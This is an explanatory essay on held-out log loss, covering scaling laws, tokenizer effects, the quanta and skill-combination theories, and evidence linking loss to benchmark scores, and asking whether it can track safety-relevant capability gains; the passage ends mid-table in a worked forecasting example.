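# Does Held-Out Log Loss Track the Capability Gains That Matter for AI Safety?

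## What does held-out log loss measure?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published their companies' curves of held-out log loss within two weeks of each other in late 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called it an excellent research tool with three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

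Held-out log loss measures how well a language model predicts text that its developers kept out of its training. The model takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one, and the text then shows which token actually came. Log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. For a text of n tokens, t₁ to tₙ, the formula is:

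L = −(1/n) × [ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

The upright bar means "given", so the last term is the probability of the final token given everything before it. A lower loss is better, and a model that put probability 1 on every correct token would have a loss of zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Many papers call this quantity cross-entropy loss. Others report its exponential, perplexity, so "log-perplexity" (the label on OpenAI's chart) is another name for log loss.

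### A sentence worked by hand

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose the sentence splits into four tokens and a model gives them the following invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 1/8 | 2.08 | 3 |
| really | 1/16 | 2.77 | 4 |
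| like | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| chocolate | 1/64 | 4.16 | 6 |
| Total | 1/16,384 | 9.70 | 14 |

Dividing 9.70 by four gives a log loss of 2.43 nats per token. The perplexity is e to the power 2.43, or about 11.3, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens at each step.

The average hides a lot of variation. "Chocolate" accounts for 43% of the total here and "like" for 7%. Over a large body of text, each string counts in proportion to how often it appears. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well language models fit different kinds of text, warns that frequent strings can dominate the average and obscure subtler differences elsewhere.

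### Prediction as compression

Sending the sentence to someone else would also take almost exactly the 14 bits in the table. Pachocki treats a predictor and a compressor as equivalent, based on Claude Shannon's work on coding. An event of probability p needs a code of about −log₂ p bits, so less likely events get longer codes.

Suppose the sender and the receiver have identical copies of the model. At each step both copies produce the same probabilities, so the sender transmits only enough information to identify the next token. Arithmetic coding compresses the whole message to within about two bits of the total in the table. As plain text, "I really like chocolate" takes 23 bytes, or 184 bits. This comparison doesn't count the model, which both sides need and which is vastly larger than the sentence. The equivalence also holds in reverse, because anyone can convert a compressor's code lengths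 into probabilities.

### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose that after the words "a cup of" the next word is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" the other 30%. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an expected loss of 0.61 nats. If it assigns each word 50%, the expected loss is 0.69. If it assigns "tea" 95%, the expected loss is 0.93, because the loss is so high in the 30% of cases where the next word is "coffee".

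Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. With log loss, any other probabilities get a worse expected score. Accuracy lacks this property, because the models that said 70% and 95% both pick "tea" as their top guess and are both right 70% of the time.

Log loss combines how often a model's top guess is right with how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show that a less accurate model can therefore have a lower loss. In the two-answer setting they analyse, a model that is right 80% of the time but always 99% confident has a loss of 0.93 nats, while one that is right 70% of the time and 70% confident has a loss of 0.61. In the extreme case, giving zero probability even once to something that occurs makes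 the loss infinite. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable.

### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a second tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and a model assigns probability 1/32 to the first piece and then 1/2 to the second. The word still has probability 1/64 and the sentence's total loss is still 14 bits, but that total is now averaged over five tokens instead of four. The loss drops from 2.43 nats per token to 1.94, and the perplexity from 11.3 to 7.0, although the predictions are no better.

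The usual repair is to divide by the size of the text:

bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × loss per token in nats ÷ ln 2

Both models in the example have a loss of 14/23, or 0.61 bits per byte. For a more realistic case, *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.29335 tokens per byte for its 825-gibibyte collection of English text, using OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer. At that rate, a loss of 2.5 nats per token is 1.06 bits per byte.

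*From Characters to Tokens* (2025) derives the conversion from the premise that the total information in a text stays the same however it is split. That holds in the chocolate example because both models give the sentence the same overall probability. Two real models with different tokenizers generally won't, and part of the difference can come from the tokenizer alone. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. Such a model's loss on every token is the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A bigger vocabulary raises the loss per token but also cuts the text into fewer tokens, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, these models have the lowest bits per byte with a vocabulary of about 24,000. With two published tokenizers that both have a vocabulary of 200,000,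 the untrained models differ by 0.88 bits per byte.

This is a flaw in a measure that many papers describe as independent of the tokenizer, though the results come from untrained models and don't establish how large the bias is between two well-trained ones. The flaw has no complete fix, because Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can give only the true distribution the best score, give identical predictions identical scores, and give all untrained models the same score. Bits per byte has the first two properties but lacks the third. A simpler, everyday risk is that someone compares losses per token across a change of tokenizer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o.

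### The floor, and the scaling law

In the tea-and-coffee case no model can get below 0.61 nats on average, because the next word really is uncertain. The general rule is that expected loss is the sum of two parts:

expected loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the truth

Entropy is the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect forecaster. The divergence, which is the loss from the model's own error, is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities are the true ones. The model that gave "tea" 95% had a loss of 0.93, of which 0.61 was entropy and 0.32 was divergence. Ordinary writing contains many names, figures, typing errors and changes of subject that the earlier text doesn't determine, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero on it.

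The floor differs from one kind of text to another. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing GPT-3's perplexity across different parts of their collection, which ranges from court opinions to chat logs, because a higher figure may only mean that the text is less predictable. No one knows how low the floor is for a given body of text. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this among the limitations that Pachocki acknowledged and Kaplan repeated.

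Loss falls towards the floor in a fairly regular way as developers train larger models on more text. Researchers describe the pattern with a formula that they call a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the held-out loss that the formula predicts.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text.
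- A, B, a and b are positive constants, which researchers estimate (along with E) by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to their losses.

The term A/N^a is the part of the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the part due to its limited training text. Both shrink slowly. If a is 0.3, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by about 19%, and halving the term takes about ten times as many parameters. E is an extrapolation beyond every model in the fit, so although it is often read as the entropy of the text, it can also include errors that more parameters and more text of the same sort would not remove. The formula predicts only loss and has no term for what a model can do.

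### Held-out text

Developers set some text aside because a large enough model can memorise much of its training text, and a low loss on memorised text is poor evidence about new text. Gao and colleagues randomly drew 0.1% of their collection for validation and another 0.1% for testing, each more than a gibibyte. They removed duplicate documents but caution that some may remain on both sides of the split, and any that do make the loss misleadingly low. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses 18,523 documents from sources including web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Wikipedia. The developers of the open model OLMo 3 had used the same documents during its training runs.

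Keeping test text out of the training data is harder when those data include much of the public internet. One solution is to use private text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, describes OpenAI's curve as the losses of 13 models on one fixed dataset from the company's own codebase. According to the undated notes *GPT 4.5*, an OpenAI employee called that codebase "a very good held out" because the company knows it is not in circulation. Ivanov instead scored open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on text that appeared after all their knowledge cutoffs.

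Statisticians with little data usually prefer cross-validation to a single held-out set. With records of 1,000 patients, they might divide the records into ten groups of 100, fit a model on nine, score it on the tenth, and repeat until every group has been the test set once. The average of the ten scores uses all the data and depends less on how the data happened to be split.

Cross-validating a large language model this way would take ten full training runs, and no developer would pay for that to get a slightly steadier number. The improvement would be small because even a thousandth of a huge collection contains hundreds of millions of tokens. Cross-validation also estimates how well a way of fitting models works, whereas a developer usually wants to evaluate the one model it has just trained and compare it with last year's model on the same text. A single fixed set allows both. However,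 the result then reflects one choice of text, which may be narrow or small (OpenAI acknowledges that its own set is small, according to Mowshowitz), and a leak of that text into later training data would spoil the comparison.

### Base models and finished models

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then post-train the base model so that people can use it, by fine-tuning it on example answers and by using reinforcement learning to reward outputs that succeed at a task. In Raschka's summary, pretraining supplies the knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge.

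Developers normally report loss for the base model, because pretraining trains it to predict text. Post-training has other aims, such as getting the model to write working code or give helpful answers. The model's probabilities then no longer need to match how often each continuation occurs in ordinary text, so its loss on that text can get worse while it becomes more useful. Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Researchers who compare loss with ability therefore often combine measurements from two stages. Ivanov, for example, compares each base model's loss with the test scores of the finished model built from it.

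### Which capability gains matter for safety

A capability gain is relevant to safety if it changes how dangerous a model could be or how closely people must watch it. Getting better at rhyming or remembering football results may lower the loss on some texts, but it doesn't count. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how some companies name in advance the capabilities that worry them and connect tests for them to decisions about development and release. Its example is the ability to help people with only basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Kaplan's main concern is AI that improves AI without human oversight, so skill at AI research is also relevant. These are all abilities, and log loss does not measure whether a model is inclined to misuse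 them.

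## How can an important improvement barely change log loss?

Wei Wang and Andrew Gelman described this problem in models of opinion polls in *Difficulty of selecting among multilevel models using predictive accuracy* (2014). Gelman later explained in a blog post, *3 reasons why you can’t always use predictive performance*, that the paper came about because he wanted to graph how prediction error fell as he added parameters to a model of polling data. But additions that he was sure had improved the model kept failing to show up in the cross-validated error.

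### Three models of 71 survey questions

Wang and Gelman took 71 questions from the Cooperative Congressional Election Survey and predicted each respondent's answer from income and state of residence. They fitted three kinds of model to every question. With no pooling, the model estimates each group from its own respondents alone, which gives erratic results in small states. Complete pooling makes every group follow one common pattern. Partial pooling lets a group depart from the common pattern, but only as far as its own data justify.

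Partial pooling had the lowest log loss, as expected, and no pooling was far worse. Gelman was surprised by how little partial pooling improved on complete pooling, which he considered plainly inferior. When a reader wondered what to use instead of predictive performance, he had no general answer, but for this survey he suggested comparing predictions for whole states rather than for individual voters.

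A small calculation explains the result. Suppose that 40% of some group are Democrats, and that several models estimate the share slightly differently. Gelman (2015), in *Anti-Abortion Democrats, Jimmy Carter Republicans, and the Missing Leap Day Babies*, gives the expected losses for the three imperfect estimates below. (The blog posts have the same figures but swap the losses for 0.38 and 0.44.)

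| Estimated share | Expected loss in nats | Excess over the best possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 0.6730 | 0 |
| 0.41 | 0.6732 | 0.0002 |
| 0.38 | 0.6739 | 0.0008 |
| 0.44 | 0.6763 | 0.0033 |

Predicting 0.44 when the true probability is 0.40 raises the expected log loss by half a per cent, but a four-point error is large in politics. Mitt Romney won 38% of the two-party vote in Massachusetts in 2012, 41% in New Jersey and 44% in Oregon, and a model of state opinion ought to distinguish between those states.

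The loss changes so little because its curve is flat around the true rate. If the true rate is q and the model predicts p, the excess loss is approximately (p − q)² / (2q(1 − q)) when the two are close. Because the error is squared, an error a tenth as large adds only a hundredth as much loss. Correcting a model that is already roughly right therefore barely lowers its loss, even if the remaining error matters to whoever uses the estimate.

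The approximation breaks down near 0 and 1, where log loss penalizes errors much more heavily. Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease and a model puts everyone's risk at one in a million. Correcting the estimate to one in a thousand leaves accuracy unchanged, because the best yes-or-no guess is still "no" for everybody. Log loss does improve, from 0.0138 to 0.0079 nats per person. But correcting this thousandfold error lowers the average by only 0.006 nats, because 999 in every 1,000 people don't have the disease.

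### Noise

There are two problems, and only one of them goes away with more data. The first is noise. In the example above, the model that predicts 0.41 has a loss of 0.89 nats on each Democrat and 0.53 on everyone else. This variation between respondents easily hides a gap of 0.003 nats between two models' average losses.

*Survey Statistics* (2026), a March post on Gelman's blog, calculates how many respondents it would take to detect the gap of 0.0031. The individual losses have a variance of about 0.032, so the standard error of their average over n people is the square root of 0.032/n. The gap is twice the standard error when n is about 13,000, and all of those people have to be in a single group, such as Missouri residents with incomes between $75,000 and $150,000.

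The figure of 13,000 respondents is too high for a direct comparison of two models. It uses the spread of one model's losses, but both models are scored on the same respondents, so most of that spread cancels in the difference between their losses. The 0.41 model's loss is 0.07 nats higher than the 0.44 model's when the respondent is a Democrat and 0.05 nats lower otherwise. Applying the same rule to these differences reduces the requirement to about 1,500 respondents.

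Comparing models this way can give clear results. In one worked example in *Cross-validation for hierarchical models*, a hierarchical model (one with partial pooling) beats a pooled model by 108.8 in total log score, with a standard error of 13.8. However, *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020) shows that the usual standard error is often too small. It is unreliable when there is little data, when outliers don't fit either model, or when the two models make similar predictions. In some cases of similar predictions, no amount of data fixes the problem. This is partly because cross-validation uses each observation to fit the models that it scores on the others, so the individual scores aren't independent.

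Developers of language models mostly avoid this problem because they use a single held-out set and have far more data. The test portion of the Pile has over 300 million tokens. Suppose the difference between two models' losses on a token has a standard deviation of 1 nat, which is probably an overestimate. If the tokens were independent, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.00006 nats. The real error is larger because neighbouring tokens share a document and a subject, but a gap of 0.002 nats would still be detectable even if the error were ten times larger. With a small private test set like OpenAI's, some of the noise returns.

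### Weighting

The second problem is that log loss counts every token equally. Suppose a skill determines one token in every 1,000, and a new model gives those tokens a probability of 0.9 instead of the old model's 0.1, so it usually succeeds where the old one usually failed. The loss on those tokens drops by ln 9, or 2.2 nats, but the average over all the text drops by only 0.0022 nats. Scoring more text would only make that estimate more precise.

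Many unremarkable changes produce a drop of that size. One is raising the probability of some common formatting token, which makes up a tenth of the text, from 0.50 to 0.511. Another is slightly more training. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, quote a well-known fit of the scaling law:

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, this gives a loss of 1.86 nats. Adding about 5% more training text lowers the loss by 0.0022 nats. So a reader of the loss curve could not tell whether the model had learned the rare skill or become very slightly better at everything, and the same problem can arise with dangerous knowledge, which can be similarly rare.

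Pollsters face a similar problem because they score predictions of individuals but care about totals. *Model validation for aggregate inferences in out-of-sample prediction* (Kennedy, Vehtari and Gelman, 2024) gives an example with two people whose true outcomes are both 0. One model predicts 0 and 1, and another predicts −2 and 2. The first model has a much lower mean squared error on the individuals, 0.5 against 4, but it predicts an average of 0.5, while the second correctly predicts an average of 0.

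This happens in realistic simulations too. *Using leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO)…* (Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) generated 100 populations of 10,000 people and fitted models with different sets of variables to unrepresentative samples. It then ranked the models by their log score on individuals. The ranking was right about which models were best and worst for estimating the population average, but it got the order of the others wrong. Adjusting the score for the make-up of the sample didn't fix this. Kuh and colleagues attribute the wrong order to errors on individuals cancelling out in the population average.

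Kennedy and colleagues propose scoring the estimate of the total itself. In their simulations, this ranked the models correctly but understated how large the errors were. For a language model, the equivalent is to measure loss separately on the tokens where a skill matters, or to test the skill directly. The rare skill above would show up clearly in the loss on its own tokens, but someone has to know beforehand which tokens those are.

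### Errors that multiply

An important gain can look small even when it affects common cases. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, the model has to get every one right, and it gives the right step a probability of 0.98 each time. Its chance of finishing is 0.98 to the power 200, or about 2%. If the probability per step rises to 0.995, the chance of finishing rises to about 37%, but the loss per step falls by only 0.015 nats, from 0.020 to 0.005.

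The two numbers are linked by a formula:

chance of success = e^(−number of steps × average loss per step)

Log loss is an average over steps, but the probability of success depends on the sum, so any improvement per step is multiplied by the number of steps before it enters the exponent. Here 200 × 0.015 is about 3, and e³ is about 20, so success becomes about 20 times as likely. On a task of five steps, the same improvement per step would raise success only from 90% to 98%. If each step takes 50 tokens to write and only one decisive token improves, loss per token falls by only 0.0003 nats.

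The example's simplifications exaggerate the effect. Real agents can notice a mistake and go back. If the model caught and corrected half its errors at both levels of reliability, its success rate would rise from 13% to 61%, a factor of 4.5 instead of 20. Errors also tend to cluster, since a model that misunderstands the task may get many steps wrong for the same reason. And a step usually has several acceptable wordings, so most of the measured loss on it may have nothing to do with whether the step is right. Even so, a long task can turn a small, steady improvement in loss into a large change in what a model can finish, which is one reason benchmark scores sometimes jump.

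### Induction heads

The examples so far have been hypothetical. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a reorganisation inside a real language model during training and compares it with what happened to the loss.

An attention head is a component that lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If the text contains "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat". In the simplest case the mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

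1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position just after it. The position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came before.
2. When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head looks for a position marked as following "cat", finds "sat", and makes that token more likely to come next.

This works for any tokens, including random sequences the model has never seen, so it is a general procedure rather than a memorised list of phrases.

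Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic tracked 34 models during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. The models acquired most of their ability to learn from context in the same period, which the researchers measured as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th. These changes appeared as a bump on the ordinary training curve.

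The evidence that the heads caused the improvement is strong for small models. Changing the architecture to let the heads form earlier or later shifted the timing of the improvement by the same amount, and disabling the heads in a trained model removed much of its ability to use context. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues call their overall case preliminary and indirect.

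The bump was visible because repetition is so common in text that the new mechanism helped with many tokens. Olsson and colleagues point out that the loss averages over many thousands of tokens, so a model suddenly learning arithmetic would make only a microscopic difference to it. Researchers could see from the total loss that something had happened, but to find out what, they had to split the loss by position in the passage and look inside the model.

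### Many separate skills under a smooth curve

If models often learn skills abruptly, it needs explaining why the overall loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the smooth curve is the sum of a huge number of small jumps. They call the units of skill or knowledge "quanta". A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic ability. The theory makes three assumptions:

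- A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends on which ones it has.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn them in that order.
- The frequencies with which quanta are useful follow a power law, so that the k-th most useful one matters in a share of cases proportional to k^−(α+1).

Suppose also that each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. The loss that remains after a model has learned the first n quanta then comes from all the rarer ones. Adding those up gives:

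L − E ∝ n^(−α)

That is a smooth power law, like the ones researchers observe. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size and the scaling law for parameters has exponent α.

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on the Pythia family of open models. If the theory is right, a model with that exponent could double its number of skills while the reducible part of its loss fell by less than 6%. With the exponent of 0.34 from the fit above, the reducible part would fall by 21%. In both cases, the model learns rarer skills later, and each new skill lowers the average loss less than the one before. The theory also implies that one could forecast when a model will acquire a capability, if anyone could estimate how often that capability helps predict the training text.

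Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem built to satisfy their assumptions. It had 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. Small neural networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but it is harder to tell whether it operates in language models, where the results are mixed.

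On about 10 million tokens from the Pile's test set, the Pythia models' most common loss was close to zero. Those tokens add almost nothing to the average. Most of the average comes from tokens with a loss between 5 and 10 bits, to which the model gave a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024. The average can also mislead because much of it reflects these badly predicted tokens, some of which presumably no one could predict.

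Michaud and colleagues also tracked the loss on individual tokens as the models got larger. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but more typically it improved at several sizes, which fits the theory only if most tokens depend on many quanta. They acknowledge that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because they had only one training run at each size.

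For a more direct test, they looked for the quanta themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped together those that seemed to rely on the same parts of the model. Many groups had a recognizable theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicted that group sizes would fall off with a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24. The method has an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory, but also with many other theories.

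Later work keeps the idea of separate skills but revises the details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model predicts the scaling exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It proposes a "domino" model, in which a network tends to learn skills one after another. This model predicts equal exponents for parameters and training steps, which is closer to published results, but both models wrongly imply in one realistic case that adding parameters wouldn't help at all. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quanta model to training runs that repeat the same text. In the extended model, repetition adds no new rare skills, so a larger language model gains less when it has little unique text to learn from.

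According to the review of earlier research in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) divided a language model's loss among groups of examples and found breakthroughs that weren't visible in the average. This supports the claim that a model can learn abruptly even while its average loss changes smoothly. It doesn't show that everything a model learns comes in indivisible units, which Michaud and colleagues thought was probably their riskiest assumption.

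### Combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal explain the same puzzle without assuming that a model either has a skill or doesn't. Their starting point is that most of the loss is the entropy of the text, which no model can remove. In the fit above, entropy accounts for 1.61 of the 1.86 nats, and the model's own error accounts for the other 0.25. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the total falls by 7%, to 1.73, but the model's own error falls by half. Arora and Goyal argue that this error is the part of the loss that matters for ability.

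They illustrate this with a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Adult readers know that "they" means the councilmen. A model that assigns equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of 0.69 nats on who feared violence, all of it avoidable.

To turn this into a theory, they suppose that understanding a passage takes several skills, chosen at random from a very large set. The Winograd sentence requires working out what a pronoun refers to, but also understanding "because" and knowing something about permits and demonstrations. Their key assumption is that multiple-choice questions about each passage could test a model's understanding, and that the model's average loss on these questions would closely track its avoidable error in predicting the text. They prove that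 suitable questions exist but concede that the questions in their proof are fairly artificial.

The paper uses this to derive a result about combinations of skills. If a model is reasonably competent at individual skills, a tenfold increase in scale that halves its avoidable error will make it about as competent at pairs of skills as it previously was at single ones. Another tenfold increase extends this to groups of four. The proof joins passages together in pairs. Each pair requires twice as many skills and contains twice as many errors as a single passage, so if the error rate halves, the pairs are as reliable as single passages were before. The theorem gives a lower bound, so actual progress could be faster.

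Ten thousand skills make about 50 million pairs and over 400 trillion groups of four. No training set could contain examples of more than a small fraction of the groups of four, so a model that handles even a tenth of them must be able to combine skills in ways it has never seen. On this theory, loss can fall by a few per cent while the number of things a model can do increases greatly.

How far we can rely on this theory depends on how closely real text resembles its model of text. The theory treats skills as mixing at random, and it covers only passages like those in the training text, so it doesn't apply to unfamiliar kinds of task. It also can't predict how fast the loss will fall within a particular field. Arora and Goyal allow for different clusters of text, such as finance or mathematics, but the overall loss is a weighted sum of the losses on all of them. If the loss falls on everyday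 writing but not on mathematics, the overall loss still falls.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) instead treats skills as points in a network and assumes that a model can combine two skills if a chain of links connects them. In random networks, a large connected group forms quite suddenly once there are enough links, so the ability to combine skills can appear suddenly too. Performance on a task that draws on skills at several levels averages over these transitions, so it improves more smoothly. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) uses a similar argument, linking two skills when they occur in the same text. Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests Arora and Goyal's theory.

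*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites work by Liu and colleagues (2026), who studied snapshots of language models during training and found that the models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. Arora and Goyal's theory suggests this order, but so do most accounts of learning. The finding doesn't test the theory's more specific claim that each halving of avoidable error doubles the number of skills a model can combine.

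## Does lower loss predict better task performance?

Among models trained on the same text, held-out loss is a good guide to what a model can do, even on rare skills that barely affect the loss. These models probably learn most abilities in a similar order, so the loss shows how far a model has progressed.

### Scores plotted against loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch, in seven sizes from 300 million to 32 billion parameters. All the models used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer and the same architecture. Du and colleagues tested them on 12 tasks and plotted each score against the training loss.

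Models of different sizes fell on the same curve of score against loss, so a small model trained for longer did as well as a large one with the same loss. On TriviaQA (trivia questions) and HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene), the correlation between score and loss was −0.99, where −1 would mean that every point lay on a downward-sloping straight line. The loss was averaged over English and Chinese text, and it predicted scores in Chinese as well as in English.

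The correlation was weaker on four harder tasks. It was −0.90 on MMLU (exam questions), −0.87 on GSM8K (mathematical word problems), and −0.88 and −0.83 on their Chinese counterparts. On all four, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Of the models that Du and colleagues trained, 28 were relatively small and saw at most 500 billion tokens. These stayed close to guessing on all four tasks, so their results alone would not have shown that scores improve at lower loss.

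*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared loss, measured in bits per character, with benchmark scores in three areas, including coding. Loss and score correlated at −0.95 on TriviaQA, −0.89 on MMLU and −0.88 on HellaSwag, and at −0.9 or stronger on every coding benchmark. The MMLU correlation strengthened to −0.93 when loss was measured on textbooks instead of general web text.

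They called the linear relation a universal principle, which is too strong. If models' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of −0.9 with loss, they would still scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so two models with the same loss could easily score several points apart. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) also questions whether the relation extends uniformly to code. It criticizes earlier work for treating code as a branch of natural language, although code has a strict grammar and formally defined abstractions.

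Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, fitted a curve that forecasters could use. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text and averaged each model's error rate over 17 tasks. The average error followed this formula:

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

L is the held-out loss, ε is the error rate of a very poor model, and k and γ are constants fitted to the data. Gadre and colleagues used this curve to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point, with experiments that took a twentieth of the computing power.

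That is the best evidence from this period that loss can predict performance in advance, but the relation holds only among models trained on the same data and only for average performance across tasks. Gadre and colleagues found individual tasks hard to predict. They also started with 46 tasks and kept only those on which a 154-million-parameter model had scored at least 10 points above chance. This filter would probably have excluded tasks with a late threshold, like the four in Du and colleagues' experiment.

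### Lower loss by unusual means

Most of these models reached a lower loss through more parameters and more text. Newer experiments test whether task scores still improve when the lower loss comes from something else. This has become a practical question because developers' computing power is growing faster than the supply of new text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tried to get the lowest possible loss from only 200 million tokens of web text. They penalised large parameter values much more heavily than usual and averaged the predictions of several models. They chose their methods by loss alone and didn't run any benchmarks until the end of the project. Models with lower loss had lower average error on three benchmarks, and the best group of models outperformed the best conventionally trained model by 9% on average. Since the benchmarks had no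 influence on the choice of methods, this is a fairer test than fitting a curve to scores the researchers had already seen.

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. They trained some on only fresh text, some on up to 64 passes over the same text, and some on machine-written paraphrases of it. When they plotted task performance against held-out bits per byte, all the runs fell on a single curve, both on average and for each task. They conclude that held-out loss is enough to predict a model's capability, however it was trained.

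The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. All the text came from one collection or from paraphrases of it, and the models were small. They were too weak to score much above chance on hard tasks such as GSM8K, so on those tasks Qin and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to the reference answer. That probability can rise steadily while the model still gets every question wrong, so the smooth curves don't rule out thresholds in accuracy.

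A third experiment compared models whose losses were much closer together. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens. They also trained seven versions with changes such as replacing some tokens at random, reversing the text, or having the model predict a token further ahead. All seven had a lower loss than the standard model and a higher average accuracy over five benchmarks. But the model with the lowest loss, 3.792, averaged 42.9%, while the most accurate averaged 43.3% with a loss of 3.870. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between loss and accuracy works out at about 0.6.

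Not all of this disagreement is due to the loss. The most accurate model beat the standard one by only 2.3 points, and a single benchmark, COPA, accounts for 2 of them. On another, PIQA, six of the seven altered models did worse than the standard one. Chen and colleagues consider the individual scores too noisy to rank the methods finely, which seems right.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) propose in *Small-Scale Experiments* that loss fully captures capability as long as the training data stay the same, and that changing the data breaks the link. This rule fits most of these results. They rely on earlier work that found the link across model sizes, designs and tokenizers. They also tested two versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models, and both versions' scores followed the same trend. Their models were tiny, however, so they could not test whether loss captures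 capability fully.

### Forecasting in two steps

Researchers usually use two curves in sequence to forecast a large model's score before training it. A scaling law converts the planned computing power into a predicted loss, and a second curve converts that loss into a score. Errors in either curve affect the forecast, by an amount that depends on how steep the second curve is.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer trains some small models and finds that their losses fit L = 1.5 + c^(−0.15), where c is the computing power as a multiple of the smallest run's. The loss is 2.50 for the smallest run and 2.21 for one ten times as large. For the planned run, which is 100 times as large as the smallest, the formula predicts 2.00.

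The task is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing scores 25%. For a single task, a common choice is an S-shaped curve:

score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(20(L − m)))

The constant m is the loss at which a model scores halfway between chance and perfect. Suppose the developer estimates m as 2.00 but the true value is 1.95.

| Model | Loss | Score if m = 2.00 | Score if m = 1.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
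| Largest small model | 2.21 | 26.1% | 25.4% |
| Planned model | 2.00 | 62.5% | 45.2% |

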